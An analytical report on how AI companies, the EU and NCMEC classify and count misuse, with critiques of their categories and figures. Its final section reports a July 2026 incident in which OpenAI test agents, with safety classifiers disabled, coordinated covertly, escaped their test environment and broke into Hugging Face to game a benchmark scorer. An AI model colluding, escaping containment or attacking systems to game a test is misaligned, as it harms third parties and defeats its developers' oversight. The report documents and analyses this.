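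Anthropic, which was in talks with MITRE about this in June, proposed categories that would apply across several techniques. One way would be to leave the techniques unchanged and add a field to each observation for who carried out the technique: a person, a person following a model's advice, or an agent acting by itself. Most of GTG-1002's 30 techniques would then carry the agent label, while the final download would count as human-directed. Somebody who only asked Claude to write malware would have no agent labels, even if they used 30 techniques. Anthropic could fill in the field from its own logs. A security company that sees only the victim's network would often have to guess from the speed and pattern of the commands, or leave the field blank.

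## What OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft publish about misuse

Guru and colleagues could look inside the accounts they studied, but all of those accounts belonged to one company's customers. Two years earlier, in *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to count misuse of every company's models by collecting news reports. They worked for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab; Jigsaw, its unit that studies online threats; and Google.org, its charity. Their 191 cases date from January 2023 to March 2024, when the misuse reported in the news mostly involved fake text, pictures and voices. The counts are out of date, but the study still shows what outsiders can and can't learn without a company's records.

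### Misuse as the news reported it

The researchers found their cases with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and with a keyword search. Two of them read each report separately, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. They identified ten tactics that exploit what a model can do, along with a second group that attacks the model itself. (Their text gives eight tactics in the second group, but their table lists nine.)

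For fake depictions of people, they asked whether the person was real or invented, whether the depiction was static or interacted in real time, and how people used it. The answers separate three tactics:

| Tactic | Person | What the depiction does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Real | Acts on the person's behalf | Phone calls in President Biden's voice that discouraged voting in New Hampshire |
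| Appropriated likeness | Real | Shows the person at a fixed moment | Photos of detained Indian wrestlers, altered to make them smile |
| Sockpuppeting | Invented | Acts as if it were a real person | Fake social media accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' role at a climate summit |

The question about real time is hard to apply. The Biden call was a recording, but the researchers classed it as impersonation, presumably because the voice seemed to speak for him. They also put sexual images in two separate categories, one for images of adults and one for images of children, even if the maker had used one of the three tactics above. They did this because companies generally ban such content however it is used.

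Nearly nine in ten cases exploited a model's abilities, and impersonation was the most common tactic. The most common goal was to influence public opinion (27 percent), followed by profit (21 percent), such as from selling AI-written books, and scams and fraud (18 percent).

Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of reported cases, but they are shares of pairings of a tactic with a goal. One case could involve several tactics and so be counted more than once. The 27 percent for influencing opinion is 66 of 249 pairings. If each of the 66 came from a different case, 35 percent of the 191 cases aimed to influence opinion. But the most common tactic under that goal appears 20 times, so the 66 pairings could come from as few as 20 cases, or about 10 percent.

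The reliance on news reports probably distorted the results more than the arithmetic did. Only three of the 249 pairings had a cyberattack as the goal, whereas Anthropic alone later banned at least 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. Some of that difference arose because models became much better at programming. But news reports are also more likely to cover a fake phone call, which thousands of people can hear, than a criminal's request to a chatbot for malware, which almost nobody sees. The researchers warned that they might have missed covert operations and less visible harms. They found only two attacks on AI systems outside research and testing, and noted that others might have happened without publicity.

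News reports also include cases that no company would count as misuse. In February 2024, for example, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for gun control. The researchers included such uses because they raise ethical concerns, but noted that they don't necessarily break a model's content policy.

### Three reports from mid-2026

A company can see misuse of its own service that never reaches the news. The table compares OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026 edition) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (July 2026 update), the web page with Anthropic's enforcement figures. The section covers Microsoft after the table because the categories Microsoft drew up with OpenAI date from February 2024.

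| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Covert influence operations | Six, including finding software flaws, autonomous malware and attacks on AI software suppliers | Banned accounts, with no breakdown; child-safety reports, with three listed groups |
| Unit of count | A cluster of accounts | A hacking group, campaign or type of malware | An account, or a report to NCMEC |
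| What gets in | Two operations that targeted American debates about AI | Developments since February that analysts chose to highlight | Every ban and every report |
| Total | Two clusters of unstated size | No figure for the Gemini accounts it disabled | 11.4 million bans; 15,079 reports |
| Scheme | The Breakout Scale, for how far an operation spread | Google's own SAIF taxonomy, for risks to AI systems | None here; ATT&CK in the separate study of 832 accounts |
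| Misuse outside its own service | Followed the operations onto the social network X | Includes attacks made with other companies' models | Not covered |
| Undetected misuse | No estimate | Says it has not found the propaganda made with Gemini in circulation | No estimate |

OpenAI's two clusters and Anthropic's 11.4 million accounts come from roughly the same half-year, but nobody can convert one figure into the other because an OpenAI cluster might contain five accounts or five thousand. Anthropic's total also includes people who did nothing harmful. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) lists being under 18 as one of the grounds for a ban, so a 16-year-old who used Claude for homework could count the same as a member of a spy ring.

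OpenAI said its two cases mattered because they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing, even though most of the posts it found attracted little or no response. In the first case, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In the second, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators criticised American trade policy, and OpenAI linked them to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

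That is a legitimate reason to publish them. But OpenAI needs data centres and its users' trust, so it also had a commercial reason to expose these operations in particular. To judge how unusual they were, readers would need to know how many equally small operations on other subjects OpenAI had stopped.

Google has a commercial interest too, since it sells security products. Its November announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), presents findings about attackers alongside a product that uses Gemini to defend against them. Selling these products gives Google a reason to prefer alarming cases to routine ones, though that doesn't make its findings wrong.

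Google's reports have a wider scope than the other two because its analysts also draw on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. In May they described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that they believed criminals had developed with AI. The code had textbook-style explanations and an invented CVSS severity score, both typical of a language model, but Google did not think the model was Gemini. If the model's developer also reported the attack, adding up the two companies' cases would count it twice.

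Google and Anthropic report different main uses of AI by attackers, but their findings can both be right because they studied different groups. Google's analysts wrote that attackers mostly use AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. In Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, the most common technique was making malware and other tools. Google follows known hacking groups and can record whatever they ask, including harmless questions. Anthropic studied accounts it had already banned for breaking its cyber rules, so somebody who only asked research questions would be less likely to be in its sample.

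How much misuse a report shows also depends on whether it counts prompts or groups. Google reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE entries and check attack code. APT45 might have sent more prompts than any other group in the report, but a count of groups would include it only once.

None of the three companies can see what people do with models they run on their own computers. OpenAI notes that China's "cyber special operations" rely mainly on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If OpenAI detects fewer Chinese operations, it could therefore be because the operators have moved to such models.

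### The same people in two companies' reports

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly investigated five state-backed hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Each company published its own account, with different labels for the same activity. One of the groups was Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group APT28.

OpenAI wrote that the group had mostly researched satellite communication and radar imaging, and had asked for help with scripts. Microsoft gave the same activity two of its LLM-themed labels, "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques". Microsoft's labels are easier to count across groups, but "reconnaissance" implies that the hackers were preparing an operation, which OpenAI's "research" does not. A reader who didn't realise that both companies were describing the same five groups would count ten.

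By 2026 OpenAI and Google were both reporting on AI-generated propaganda, but they judged it by different standards. OpenAI calls such campaigns "covert influence operations" and rates them on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, from one to six. It placed the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in Category One, for activity that stays on a single platform and does not reach a wider audience.

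Google calls such campaigns "information operations". In May its analysts asked mainly whether AI had given the campaigns new abilities, and concluded that none of the attempts they saw had produced a breakthrough. They also included Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign whose videos apparently used cloned voices of real journalists. The analysts found those videos on the open internet, so they could report the campaign without knowing whose model had made the voices.

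A propaganda campaign could therefore be serious by OpenAI's standard and unremarkable by Google's. "Dark Clark", one of the two operations in OpenAI's October report, might be an example. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated it five out of six, although few of the operations the company tracks rise above one or two. Its Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and spread false stories about Ukraine. They also released a fake recording of an employee of Bolivia's state water company warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

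This rating describes the whole operation, not ChatGPT's contribution. Local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the centre's material (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT partly for office work, such as writing updates for their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). Those updates, which discussed pay and hiring, helped OpenAI work out that the Russians controlled the centre.

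The same applies to the International Burke Institute, a fake expert community that OpenAI exposed in August. OpenAI placed it at the lower end of Category Three, which requires several platforms and some sign of a real audience. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, but not to write the articles on it. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere. If the operators had written their posts by hand, the institute might have merited much the same rating, but OpenAI would probably never have found it.

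### How OpenAI's categories changed

OpenAI's first report, in February 2024, selected cases by who was responsible, and covered state-backed hackers. Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) selected them by behaviour. It covered people who hid their identity or intentions while trying to sway opinion or politics, whether or not a government was behind them. In October 2024 OpenAI put influence and cyber operations in a single report.

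| Report | Subject | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | State-backed hackers | 5 |
| May 2024 | Covert influence operations | 5 |
| June 2025 | Influence, hacking, scams and deceptive job applications | 10 |
| June 2026 | Influence operations about American AI policy | 2 |
| August 2026 | A fake expert community | 1 |
| September 2026 | A campaign to copy a model's abilities | 1 |
| October 2026 | A fake research centre and fake journalists | 2 |

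OpenAI's June 2025 report, its widest in the table, sorted its ten cases by more than one principle. "Scam" describes a harm, "cyber operation" a type of activity, and "recidivist" an operator OpenAI had caught before. An influence operation that returned after a ban could therefore fit two headings. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, had separate headings for romance scams and other scams, and added one for "virtual targeting".

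OpenAI's reports on state-backed hackers and on influence operations did not cover scams, however many scam accounts the company was closing, so this sequence does not show that scammers began using ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI had also begun to publish short reports on one subject instead of long collections, so the drop from ten cases to one or two is not evidence of less misuse.

OpenAI also changed how it publishes individual cases. Its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) is a separate web page that reproduces a case from the June report. Someone who counted cases across all the pages and reports on OpenAI's website would count that campaign twice.

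The word "operation" can cover several kinds of misuse. People in the "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster also tried to get ChatGPT to write insults about Chinese dissidents, and the model refused to produce personal attacks on one of them. A company that counted harassment separately might list the cluster twice. The refused request would be left out if the company counted only successful misuse. Dark Clark would receive at least two of the tactic labels used by Marchal and colleagues: sockpuppeting for the invented head of the research centre, and impersonation for a fake recording of a Ukrainian consul.

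The high ratings in October 2026 are better evidence of a change in misuse than the number of cases is, because OpenAI had used the same scale in June and August. Outsiders can also verify the denials and fact-checks without OpenAI's records, because they came from governments and journalists. This evidence supports a claim about one unusually successful Russian operation, but two cases are too few to show that influence operations in general have become more effective.

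Some of what looked new in October had also been done before. The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had already described a similar case, in which a Chinese operator placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media.

Google's reports contain another kind of evidence that misuse itself has changed. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, and Gemini replies with instructions on where to tap or swipe. The security company ESET first identified the program, and Google's analysts then found further functions in its code. This behaviour exists however Google classifies it, but one program doesn't show how common such malware is.

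### How Anthropic's tables changed

Anthropic's transparency page has had a more stable structure. According to the company's announcement, it launched with five measures: banned accounts, appeals, overturned bans, reports to NCMEC, and government requests for data. All five remained in July 2026. But the rules and units behind them changed, as the first section describes, so figures for most pairs of half-years are hard to compare.

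Anthropic said it reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025) and 613 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). This earliest pair of figures is the best for comparison because Anthropic named the same unit, detection method (matching known images) and grounds for banning an account for both periods.

Between those two half-years, reported content rose by 46 percent while bans fell by 37 percent. The stated rules didn't change, so category drift is a less likely explanation than for later periods. Reported content may have risen because more people uploaded known abuse images, Anthropic scanned more uploads, or a few users uploaded many images each. Bans may have fallen because fewer people created accounts in bulk. Anthropic did not publish the number of active accounts or scanned files, so outsiders can't calculate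 a rate for either measure.

Anthropic has since begun to break down the child-safety figure by detection method. Counting bans by the rule each user broke would help explain why bans rose nearly eightfold in early 2026.

### A review of thirty companies

In December 2025 the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, compared thirty AI companies in the United States and China. Its report, *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China*, found that 60 percent of the American companies published threat information and none of the Chinese companies did. If half of the thirty were American, that would be nine companies.

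The criterion was whether a company published detailed information on novel risks involving its products, services or customers. This is a sensible minimum, but all companies that meet it count equally in the headline result, so Google's several reports a year would count for no more than one detailed report from a smaller company. The word "novel" also means companies get little credit for reporting ordinary fraud, which may harm more people than a new type of malware.

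The result reflects only what companies publish. A company would fail if it detected a lot of misuse but told no one, and might pass by publishing a single striking case even if it investigated little. Some of the Chinese companies may report misuse to their government instead of the public.

The think tank is not neutral either, since it published the review through a project that argues the United States should lead the "open world" to victory in AI. But a slightly favourable reading of the criterion could not explain a gap between 60 percent and zero, so American companies very probably do publish more.

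### Case studies and statistics

OpenAI and Google publish mostly case studies, which defenders can act on. When Google's analysts found the zero-day exploit, they told the maker of the affected software and may have prevented a mass attack. Their description of PROMPTSPY explains how it places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that nothing happens when the victim taps it. A designer of phone security software can look for that technique, but could do nothing if told only that Google had found one more malicious program.

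Case studies also help companies recognise each other's offenders. In October 2025 OpenAI used the detail in Anthropic's account of an operation to connect it with one that OpenAI had named "A2Z". When OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, it showed that the website presented an Australian professor of food science as an expert on migration, which allowed her and others whose names the operators had used to object.

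Another argument for case studies is that a company can leave out details that would reveal how it catches offenders. Offenders do study detection methods. One of the Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report had written an analysis of how Facebook detects coordinated accounts, with advice on keeping backups. If a company published weekly ban counts for each category and detection method, such a person could try new tactics and use the counts to see which ones worked.

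That is a good reason to avoid very detailed or frequent statistics, but it hardly applies to publishing a fraud total every six months. Case studies can reveal more. OpenAI explained that one clue to the Burke Institute's origins was the phrase "the Svetofor coalition", which mistranslated the German "traffic-light coalition" by using the Slavic word for a traffic light. The next operator will probably check for such mistakes.

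Case studies are also poor evidence of trends. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's finding from September that criminals and state-backed hackers "increasingly" use AI to automate their attacks. That is very plausible, but measuring the increase would require counts from two periods made under the same rules. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attackers' use of "Gemini and other non-Google tools". If more cases now come from outside Gemini, the number of cases could rise because Google's analysts are looking in more places.

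Statistics also cover mistaken bans, which the case studies in threat reports leave out because they describe offenders the company is confident it has caught. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. The customers affected had not broken the rules, or at least not badly enough to lose their accounts.

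## Two shared reporting forms and the figures they produced

Companies that publish voluntary threat reports choose their own categories and units, so requiring a shared form seems an obvious improvement. The European Union already has one for content moderation, which includes removing posts and suspending accounts, and the United States has one for suspected child sexual exploitation. Neither form covers AI misuse as a whole, but both have a place to record AI-generated material.

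### The EU's form for moderation decisions

Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, a platform that restricts a user's content or account must send them a "statement of reasons". According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must state the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the content broke, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. Platforms also send a copy without personal data to the European Commission's public Transparency Database, where each entry represents one moderation decision.

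Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, describe the original form. Its main fields were:

- the ground for the decision, either that the content was illegal or that it broke the platform's terms
- one of 14 categories, such as "scams and fraud"
- the type of content, such as text, video, "synthetic media" (which includes AI-generated content) or "other"
- the type of restriction, for example on an account, on a post's visibility or on payments
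- whether automated tools detected the content, and whether they made the decision fully, partly or not at all

A platform could add further categories and pick from 55 keywords that narrowed the category down, but these fields were optional.

Despite its name, the category "scope of platform service" works much like a catch-all. It covers anything a platform considers outside its service, including nudity, forbidden goods, age-restricted content and posts in the wrong language. A platform that removed a nude photograph could therefore report it under this category or under "pornography or sexualized content".

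### The first hundred days

Sixteen large platforms filed about 1.49 billion statements between September 25, 2023 and January 2, 2024. Google Shopping filed more than two-thirds of them, and the clothing retailer Zalando filed nine. Trujillo and colleagues limited their audit to eight social networks, which had filed 353.12 million.

"Scope of platform service" was the most common category on five of the eight platforms: YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Instagram. Those five filed about 82 percent of the statements in the audit. On Pinterest and X, the most common category was pornography or sexualized content.

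TikTok and Pinterest may therefore have been removing much the same material under different names. Trujillo and colleagues suspected that all the platforms mostly moderated adult content, but they couldn't confirm it because so few statements had useful keywords. Four of the eight platforms used no keywords at all. YouTube added a keyword to about 83 percent of its statements, but always the keyword "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own categories to the form's.

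The figures for AI-generated content were even less reliable. X labelled 99.8 percent of its 466,400 statements as synthetic media, and most of them as pornography or sexualized content. But in X's transparency report, which covered some of the same weeks, 95 percent of the actions against accounts were for spam and platform manipulation. Anyone using the database to find where AI-generated content was most common would have concluded that nearly all of X's moderation concerned it.

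Other entries also conflicted with the platforms' own reports:

| Platform | In the database | In its own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | 466,400 decisions in 100 days, none automated | About 2.05 million actions in 54 days, most of them automated |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions | 94% of removed content removed automatically |
| Instagram | No fully automated decisions | 98% of removed content removed automatically |
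| TikTok | 95% of removals automated | 45% of removals automated |

The periods only partly overlap, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. For Facebook and Instagram, the likely cause is a difference in definition. Their owner, Meta, says people check the accuracy of its automated systems, which may be why it described the decisions as partly automated. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that description because nobody takes part in the removal itself.

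The law gives priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations that national authorities appoint. Snapchat credited trusted flaggers in several hundred statements before any authority had appointed one. This looks like an honest mistake, since Snapchat had its own programme with the same name.

The form was partly at fault because it had no content type for accounts, so platforms that suspended one had to choose "other" and explain in a text box. Platforms also had only a few months to adapt their systems after a public consultation on the draft in mid-2023. Those problems don't excuse X's claim that it never used automation, which its own report contradicts.

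### The revised form of 2025

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish periodic reports with totals. Each platform used its own format until July 1, 2025, when the Commission began requiring common machine-readable templates. It also slightly adjusted the database's structure and categories to match. Auditors could then use software to compare the reports' totals with the database, instead of copying numbers out of the reports by hand.

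Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) did this for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The same eight networks had filed 630.27 million statements. The table shows decisions that each platform made on its own initiative because content broke its terms. The two columns should match.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Own report (millions) |
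|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The first four rows agree to within 10 percent, so the form can produce consistent figures. But YouTube reported more than 170 times as many decisions about users' content as it filed in the database, even though its figures for advertisements nearly matched.

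For legal notices, in which somebody tells a platform that content is illegal, Snapchat's figure is higher in the database than in its report. The database has 1,755,538 decisions that followed such notices, and the report has 2,961. Snapchat may have treated ordinary user complaints as legal notices in the database but not in its report. That would not explain why the report has eight times as many own-initiative decisions as the database has Snapchat statements in total.

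Trujillo and colleagues could not establish the causes from the data, but they list reporting errors, different counting rules and different readings of the law as possible causes. They suspected that separate teams prepared X's report and its database entries, because the report was far more complete.

Several problems remained after the revision. Facebook and Instagram still filed more than three-quarters of their statements under the content type "other", with the label "accounts". X still described almost all its cases as synthetic media, while TikTok never used that label. A ranking by AI-generated content would therefore put X far above TikTok, but the gap would reflect how the two companies fill in forms more than how their users behave.

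Both audits recommend making more of the optional fields compulsory. This would probably help, but a company can still fill in a compulsory field with "other" and reveal nothing, as YouTube's keywords show.

Rates per user also depend on how long each audit ran and which users it counted. The 2026 audit reports that Pinterest filed about two statements per user, compared with about 0.5 in the first audit. But the first audit covered 100 days and divided by 124 million logged-in users, while the 2026 audit covered 184 days and divided by 84.6 million active users. Pinterest's statements per day rose by only about half, from roughly 603,000 to 919,000.

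Despite these problems, the database lets outsiders download the individual decisions, recount them and check the result against the company's published total, which separate company reports do not allow. X's transparency report was detailed and mostly coherent, and without the database its readers would have had no second record that contradicted it.

### The "Generative AI" mark

In the United States, companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the clearing house NCMEC. The form has a checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the form's technical documentation, ticking the box means only that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated.

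Companies used the mark more broadly. Drawing on interviews with AI companies and NCMEC, Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that it could mean a newly generated image, a written request for one, an attempt to upload a known image as part of a prompt, or old material that a company had found in its training data. Companies could specify which they meant in a text box, but they didn't have to.

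NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives these yearly totals:

| Year | Reports linked to generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million |

A full-year figure for 2026 is not yet possible. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff asked NCMEC for yearly counts up to the first quarter of 2026. His first question was what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus", NCMEC's term for these reports (Ossoff, 2026).

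The ambiguity had already misled the public. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the next day's correction, in which the newspaper said that the figure also included attempts to create such images. But Amazon had filed 380,000 (78 percent) of the reports, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material or attempts to make it.

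### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon had been using hash matching to check images and videos from the public web for known child sexual abuse material before training its models on them. In January 2026, the company told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false matches, according to The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's article, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

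In an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had reported 1,098,047 possible cases from training data in 2025. Its staff reviewed them and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6 percent, as false matches.

The public explanation of these reports therefore changed twice in nine months. Readers first thought the reports were about AI-generated images, then about old photographs of real victims, and finally learned that nearly all the reports were mistakes. Pfefferkorn accepted the second explanation in her original January letter and added the problem of false matches in an update the next day.

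NCMEC had complained about the reports before it knew that most were wrong. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. She called them "inactionable". NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file or its digital fingerprint.

Amazon replied that it did not have the missing details because of how it obtained the data. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, however, NCMEC wrote to the Senate that an Amazon representative had said the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain" information about the content or the user. Amazon later gave NCMEC web addresses for confirmed material, so it evidently could have supplied at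 least some of the information earlier.

### What the 2025 total contained

In March 2026, NCMEC published a breakdown of the 1.5 million reports.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies said they had found in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made material | More than 7,000 |
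| Users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate such material | More than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an existing abuse file, without a written prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chats | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell how anyone had used it | More than 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain. The listed groups account for about 330,000 of these, and the other roughly 70,000 are in none of the groups. For about half of the 400,000, the published figures do not show what part AI played.

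NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also gives a figure of more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made abuse material. This matches the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. Four-fifths of that sum comes from the fifth row, where the existing file may be a photograph of a real child and the AI system may have produced nothing. Uploading such a photograph to a chatbot is probably a serious crime, but a reader could easily mistake the 182,000 for a count of generated images.

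The breakdown also shows that the first corrections went too far. McNulty had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", though this remark may have been only about training data. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. The 182,000 reports in NCMEC's narrower figure are nearly three times its entire AI-related total for 2024, so abuse of AI tools probably did increase, but by much less than the headline figure implied. Better detection may account for part of the increase.

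The size of the increase is uncertain. In November 2026, the research institute Childlight reported a rise from 4,700 reports in 2023 to over 400,000 in 2025, which is the source of the headline figure in IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Childlight's 2025 figure apparently excludes Amazon's reports, but the Amazon unit that filed them also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. AI-related reports from other sources rose about elevenfold from 2024 to 2025 if all of those 30,759 counted as AI-related, and about sixfold if none did.

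A report is also a different unit from a victim or an image, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies labelled just over 11,000 in the same period, although the form had let them do so since October 2023. The files companies labelled are far too few to account for the 1.5 million reports, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* confirms that the total also includes files its own staff labelled, along with chats and other activity connected to AI "in some way".

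### Optional detail and better reports

The two forms produced confusing figures for opposite reasons. Platforms could file the same nude photograph under different EU categories, while NCMEC's mark covered both a new AI-generated image and a decades-old photograph from a dataset. The EU needs firmer rules for choosing between its categories, and NCMEC needs separate fields for where a company found the material and how AI was involved.

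NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its system to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It also warned that reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to enter. The EU's experience supports this, since half the social networks used none of the 55 optional keywords. But NCMEC's form gave companies no simple way to say "found in training data", so the confusion wasn't entirely their fault.

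Because NCMEC received all the reports, it could see that Amazon's were unlike everyone else's, and it published a list of companies whose reports mostly lacked a location. In April 2026 the Senate committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, demanded explanations from Amazon and seven other companies.

By August, Amazon was having people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included the files and their web addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Elon Musk's xAI had started to include the prompts behind generated images, which should make it easier to tell a request from a finished picture. The committee credits its inquiry for these changes. NCMEC agrees that the inquiry helped, but it had already noticed better reports from both companies in early 2026.

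Amazon's new checks will make the 2026 total hard to compare with 2025's. If the company finds as much abuse material in its training data as it did in 2025, it will file about 4,400 reports, down from 1.1 million. Even if all other AI-related reports doubled to about 800,000, NCMEC's total would still fall by nearly half.

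## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents, which had no human attacker

Most of the misuse categories described so far depend on a person deciding to do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so there was no customer to ban or criminal to arrest.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

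OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of those joined the attack. They got out of their test environment, found login details left exposed on the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

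The investigators also read the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help other agents cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's report gives more weight to another motive, stealing the solutions.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The agent counts are therefore approximate, and the motive is less certain than the break-in itself, which Hugging Face had recorded independently.

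### Five ways to classify it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, was the first public account of the intrusion, which it called "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know whose model the system used. It supposed that an attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used one that anyone can download, and it reported the case to law enforcement.

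Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". By the end of August, OpenAI was also using the AI research terms "misaligned behavior" (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) and "reward hacking" (earning a good score without doing the task properly) in its technical report.

| Classification | What it records | What it omits | Who would count it | Would it enter a misuse total? |
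|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-policy violation | A customer who broke the rules | The whole event, since no customer took part | Nobody | No |
| ATT&CK intrusion | Stolen logins, movement between systems, copied data | That nobody ordered the attack | Hugging Face and security companies | Only if the total counts attacks rather than customers |
| Software vulnerability | Flaws in particular products | The exposed logins and the attack itself | The products' makers | No |
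| Model malfunction | The training and test conditions behind the behaviour | The harm to Hugging Face | OpenAI's researchers | No |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's failure to contain and notice its agents | How the agents got in | Regulators | No |

Usage policies apply only to customers, so a count of banned accounts, such as Anthropic's, would be the same whether or not the intrusion had happened. OpenAI's threat reports from August, September and October 2026 all covered other subjects.

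A count of flagged messages might have included the investigators' requests but missed the attack, because the agents ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. They finished the work with an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI's classifiers also interfered with METR's investigation until the company let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol with the classifiers turned off.

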